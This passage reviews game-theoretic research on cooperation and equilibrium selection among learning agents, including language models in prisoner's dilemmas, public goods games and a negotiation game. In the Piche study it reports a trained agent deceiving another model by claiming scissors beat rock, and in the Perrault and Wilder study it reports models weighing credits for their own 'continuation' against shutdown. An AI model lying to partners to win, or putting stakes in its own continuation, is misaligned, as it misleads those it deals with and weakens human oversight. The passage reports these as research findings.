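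These results may understate the problem. In some runs of Bach or Stravinsky, agents meant to maximise the total payoff learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those runs. Agents with the same principle would have clashed more often if the researchers had kept them.

### Ways to resolve the disagreement

Designers could agree on a principle before training. This works in simple games, but Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination to become impractical as systems grow more complex.

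Sharing rewards can also narrow the disagreement. In Bach or Stravinsky, the second agent receives 4 − 3s at the Bach outcome and 2 at the Stravinsky outcome, so it prefers Bach when s is below 2/3. If each agent gives away 40% of its reward, the agents receive 2.8 and 2.2 at Bach and 2 each at Stravinsky, so both prefer Bach. But Stravinsky remains a strict equilibrium, so separate training runs could still settle on different composers.

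Another option is to train agents that can follow several principles. Stastny and colleagues modified their tit-for-tat agent so that it checks whether an unexpected action fits another acceptable principle before punishing it. If the action fits, the agent picks again at random from its list of principles. In the grid game, making one agent flexible raised the worst mixed score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

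Flexibility has a drawback, which the earlier draft illustrates with a simple protocol for Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent announces which principles it will accept, and the agents choose at random from those they both accept. If there are none, each follows the principle that favours it.

| | Total only | Equality only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Equality only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
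| **Either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents accept either principle, the first can raise its reward from 3 to 4 by insisting on the total, and the second can raise its reward from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, they get nothing. Under this protocol, the disagreement becomes something like a game of chicken, in which each agent wants the other to be flexible. If the agents cared only about matching, both would do best by announcing that they accept either principle.

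A cleverer policy cannot fully escape this trade-off. Suppose the first agent's policy is part of an equilibrium at Bach and the second's is part of one at Stravinsky. When they meet, the first agent can get at most 2, because otherwise the Stravinsky pair would not have been in equilibrium. The second can get at most 1, because otherwise the Bach pair would not have been. Together they earn at most 3, compared with 4 or 5 if they had agreed. A pair that earns more must include at least one policy that is not part of such an equilibrium.

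Weis and colleagues trained agents against varied partners, which might teach them to recognise unfamiliar conventions. However, they tested this training only in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents had no conflict over which cooperative outcome to choose. The agents' ability to adapt also made them open to extortion, so a stubborn partner might get its preferred outcome.

Agents could also keep learning after they meet. Stastny and colleagues' agents had stopped learning by then, but Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents kept training with their new partners and recovered most of their lost profits. Continued learning could also end the miscoordination in Bach or Stravinsky, but the agent that adapted faster would probably end up at the concert its partner preferred.

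## Language-model agents

A language model has already learned from a large amount of text before it plays any game. Researchers can study how a pretrained model plays when given a description of a game, or where several models settle when reinforcement learning keeps adjusting them as they play each other. Only the second case resembles the learning in most proofs and simulations, although a pretrained model can also adapt within a game by reading the record of earlier rounds.

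The play of pretrained language models is only a weak test of the Nash prediction, because the prediction assumes that agents pursue the stated rewards. A model may have picked up other goals in training, such as being fair or helpful. Consider a prisoner's dilemma that gives each agent 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and gives 4 to a lone defector and 0 to its partner. An agent does best by cooperating if it gives its partner's reward more than a third of the weight it gives its own. Two such agents would both cooperate, which is an equilibrium given their actual goals, but an observer who knew only the stated rewards would think the prediction had failed.

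Famous games also appear in the training data. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies, and the models did about as well as the best of those strategies. But their training data may have included accounts of such tournaments and the strategies that win them. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out the game's name and giving the actions neutral labels.

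### Dilemmas played once

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. In the public goods game, three players equally split 1.5 times the total contribution, so each player gets back half of what it puts in. Every combination of models played three times.

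The five newer models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost every time, which matches the equilibrium. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but about 20% of the time in the public goods game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had linked free-riding to models trained to reason step by step, such as o1-mini, whose output included the explanation that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. But two of the five defecting models that Tewolde and colleagues tested lacked this kind of reasoning.

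These games are the easiest case for the theory, because defection is the best choice in both, whatever the others do. Smaller models and other instructions still produced different results. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several open models with about 7 billion parameters cooperated more than 80% of the time with partners that kept changing, compared with 28.5% for people. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), contributions to a public good depended on whether the researchers called the game "Teamwork" or "Taxation", and rose from 39% of the available money to 63% when each agent had $80 instead of $20, although neither change affects which contribution earns an agent the most.

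### Dilemmas played repeatedly

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The cooperation games included prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and a common-resource dilemma. The prompt contained the rules, the number of rounds and the history so far. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

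| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 72% | 56% | 1.5% |
| Last round | 57% | 0% | Under 3% |
| After the partner cooperated | 93% | 78% | 2% |
| After the partner defected | 5% | 3% | 1% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the most advanced models in the study played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, so they should be judged by how well they responded to those strategies. The equilibrium, which is to defect in every round if both players know the game lasts ten rounds, is the wrong benchmark for them. Against tit-for-tat, an agent earns 14 points by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden switch to defection in the last round is therefore a good response to tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 often gave up the extra 2 points, either because it valued something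 besides its own score or because it did not reason this way about the last round.

The comparison between models is also uneven. The advanced models played each game once against each fixed strategy, whereas GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. This difference cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, since GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated even after its partner had done so. It could, however, affect smaller differences between models.

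*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found much smaller differences between Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. The study ran each condition ten times, and the partner's strategy affected cooperation far more than the model did. GPT-5.2 cooperated 54% of the time in this study but almost never in Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games, so a model's cooperation rate depends on the game.

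Tewolde and colleagues also added features to their dilemmas that make cooperation possible in equilibrium. In some versions, pairs played repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In others, models met new partners whose records they could see, could let a mediator choose for them, or could sign contracts that attached payments to actions. The table shows how much of the gain from universal cooperation the models achieved on average across the four dilemmas.

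| Added feature | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation | 23% to 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Equilibrium analysis does not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium with each feature, but that universal defection remains one too. The differences therefore depend on which equilibrium the models reach. The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. This population achieved at least 99% of the possible gain with repetition, mediators or contracts, compared with 2% without any added feature.

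### Agents that infer their partner's strategy

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents approach a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games, without further training, if they reason in a particular way. Each agent has a list of strategies its partner might be using and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang argues that this procedure describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because language models sample their answers.

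Responding to one randomly drawn strategy is not ideal, but the loss is limited. If the agent gives the listed strategies probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

If an agent assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two strategies its partner might be using, the limit is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. The agent's play therefore approaches a best response to its beliefs as it becomes surer of its partner's strategy. If its forecasts also become accurate, its play approaches a best response to what the partner actually does.

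Kang concludes that, from some round onwards, play will almost certainly stay close to the play that some approximate equilibrium of the remaining game would produce. The theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium or how long the agents will take to approach it. Simpler agents, which predict only their partner's next move and respond to it, reach an equilibrium of the single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

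The proof requires the agents to see each other's actions and to follow through on the plans they choose. It also excludes a class of games that includes matching pennies. The most demanding assumption is that each agent's list contains its partner's true strategy, and that experience eventually rules out any listed strategy that would call for a different response. The partner is also learning, so its true strategy includes how it updates its beliefs and draws from its own list. Kang points out that this whole procedure counts as one fixed strategy, because it specifies a reaction to every possible history. But a short list of simple rules is unlikely to contain it.

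An agent that doesn't know its rewards in advance also needs a list of possible reward tables that includes the correct one. It learns which table is correct from noisy observations of its own rewards.

Kang tested the theory with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The copies played the prisoner's dilemma, Battle of the Sexes (a game like Bach or Stravinsky) and three games based on markets and aid. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 0 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got −5. Every game lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round.

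The researcher compared three methods. In the first, the model answered directly with its reasoning turned off. In the second, it predicted its partner's next move before choosing its own. In the third, the full method, the model named a strategy its partner might be using, and a search procedure simulated possible responses and chose the best. The table shows the range of results across the five games for rounds 190 to 200, based on 20 runs per game and method.

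| Rewards and measure | Direct answer | Next-move prediction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rewards, any equilibrium action | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Known rewards, cooperative target | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Unknown rewards, any equilibrium action | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Unknown rewards, cooperative target | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The "any equilibrium" measure is easy to satisfy. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count, so agents choosing at random would score 50%. The cooperative target is stricter, but in these experiments the prompt described the target strategies and told each agent to expect its partner to follow them. The results therefore show that the full method can carry out a cooperative plan, as Kang also acknowledges, but not that agents would find such a plan themselves or that separately designed agents would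 choose the same one. The score also counts only the actions agents took, so it doesn't test whether they would punish a defector.

Next-move prediction should fail in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the best response to any predicted move. Its 0% score in Battle of the Sexes is surprising, because matching the partner's predicted move is a best response there. An agent that expected its partner to follow the target should have followed it too. A lack of foresight therefore can't explain the whole gap between the methods.

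### Training language models together

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play against themselves. They used a policy-gradient method that compares each game's return with the average return from other games with the same random events. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Affonso's rewards, every model initially earned more than it would from mutual defection, then learned to defect.

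The researchers also designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other. Each agent sees only part of the information needed to tell which agent values the coins more, so they exchange messages before each demands some of the coins. If the demands add up to more than ten, each agent gets coins in proportion to its demand. Asking for more always brings an agent more coins, so demanding all ten is dominant in a single round. If both agents do this, they earn 27.5 each on average, but they would average 50 each if all the coins went to whichever agent valued them more.

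The table shows the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen-2.5-7B models, from eight training runs. Some agents learned from their own rewards and others from the sum of both agents' rewards, which creates the same incentives as full sharing. A third group used Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that rewards partners for good treatment and punishes them for bad.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
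|---|---|---|
| Both learned from own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both learned from summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward, own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Both Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents that learned from their own rewards settled at the single-round equilibrium. Those that learned from summed rewards came close to the cooperative outcome. A selfish agent paired with one of these cooperators earned 50.6, only 0.7 more than cooperators earned with each other, but its partner's reward fell by 32.4. The cooperative pair could therefore have low exploitability under the original rewards and still be very vulnerable to a selfish partner.

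Piche and colleagues tested only no sharing and full sharing, but simple algebra gives the points in between where the incentives change. Suppose each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. An agent that values coins at 1 loses s and gains 10(1 − s) when it gives one up to an agent that values them at 10. It therefore prefers to give up its coins when s is below 10/11, so giving away just over 9% of each reward would be enough. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is dominant only when s is below 3/5. At s = 0.85, agents that follow these incentives should cooperate over the coins and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Training language models on both games at that value would test whether they do.

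The researchers also ran a form of retraining test, in which they trained new agents against frozen opponents. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, earned more and more in Trust-and-Split. The agents in this game used hands of rock, paper or scissors to determine who valued the coins more, and the trained agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. The agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate and could not gain an advantage. This suggests that the Advantage Alignment agents were close to an equilibrium, although two of their eight training runs had ended in greedy play.

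Weis and colleagues got smaller networks to cooperate with ordinary reinforcement learning by training them against varied partners. Piche and colleagues added less variety, by having agents also play against earlier versions of themselves. All three runs that did this without the Advantage Alignment term still ended in greedy play, so an agent's earlier versions may not be different enough to produce cooperation.

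### Copies of one model

To test for a Nash equilibrium, we change one agent's strategy and hold the others fixed. This makes less sense for two copies of a model that see the same prompt and always give the same answer, because one cannot defect while the other cooperates. In a prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the copies can only get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, which seems to be a good reason to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) connects this argument with evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose.

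The argument fails under causal decision theory because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The copies choose alike because they share the same weights. Whatever the other copy does, an agent earns 1 more by defecting, so under this theory it should defect however similar they are. Kundu and colleagues call the evidential argument controversial and do not try to settle which theory is right.

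Programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate without resolving this dispute. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, and a program that defects cannot exploit them. FairBot doesn't need its partner to be an exact copy, and a designer who reasons causally could also choose it, because FairBot's code affects what its partner does. Language models, however, don't choose their actions by searching for such proofs.

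Kundu and colleagues extend the evidential argument to agents that are only partly alike. When an agent considers changing its strategy, it assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise stay put. A symmetric outcome is an equilibrium if no such change looks profitable. At b = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1, the agents choose the best outcome in which they all use the same strategy. If both agents are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, one that considers defecting expects

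b · 1 + (1 − b) · 4 = 4 − 3b,

which is less than 3 when b is above 1/3. The same threshold makes switching to cooperation worthwhile when both are defecting, so above it mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind.

In this game, a similarity of b affects incentives in the same way as sharing rewards with s = 1/(1 + b). The threshold of b = 1/3 corresponds to s = 3/4, the self-interest level of the game, and b = 1 corresponds to full sharing. Exact copies that accept the evidential argument would therefore act as if they shared their rewards fully, even though each keeps all of its own reward.

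Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their partner, at levels from 0% to 100%, and took ten samples at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. Six models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, but never at 100%. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in games with more than two players.

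The models' written reasoning helps explain where they switched. Many treated the score as the probability that their partner would make the same choice. With Tewolde and colleagues' rewards, cooperating is then better at scores above 50% if a partner that doesn't match always defects, and above 75% if it always does the opposite of what the model does. Both assumptions appeared in the models' reasoning, but the first was more common.

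However, the models often cooperated without good evidence that they were alike. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high similarity scores even when the prompt explained that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. The researchers also measured real similarity by comparing the models' answers to a difficult knowledge exam. The answers differed so much that the models defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points, where full cooperation would have earned 2. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave much higher similarity scores, and their average rose to 1.62 points.

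Models may also cooperate with copies because they care about them. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested this by having a model choose credits and tasks for itself and another instance, which had no part in the decision. They described the other instance as the model's "continuation", its "fork" or a different model. GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for a continuation or a fork as much as credits for itself. It often accepted shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The descriptions of the two were otherwise identical, so the evidential argument can't explain the difference.

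Perrault and Wilder then told the models that the test would be repeated many times and that the average credits each model earned would be measured. This strengthens the case for helping copies, because copies would make similar choices when they were the ones deciding. But GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative. Claude Fable 5.1, which had been generous to almost every partner, gave more weight to credits for its own continuation or fork than to credits for other models, in line with this argument. The researchers caution that small changes in wording can greatly alter how current models behave.

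Reinforcement learning can teach two copies of a model to defect even though both would earn more by cooperating. Consider a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each has an expected reward of 1 + 2p, which rises with p. But ordinary policy gradient treats the partner's probability as fixed, as causal decision theory does, so it lowers p for both. This helps to explain why Piche and colleagues' models learned to defect while playing against themselves.
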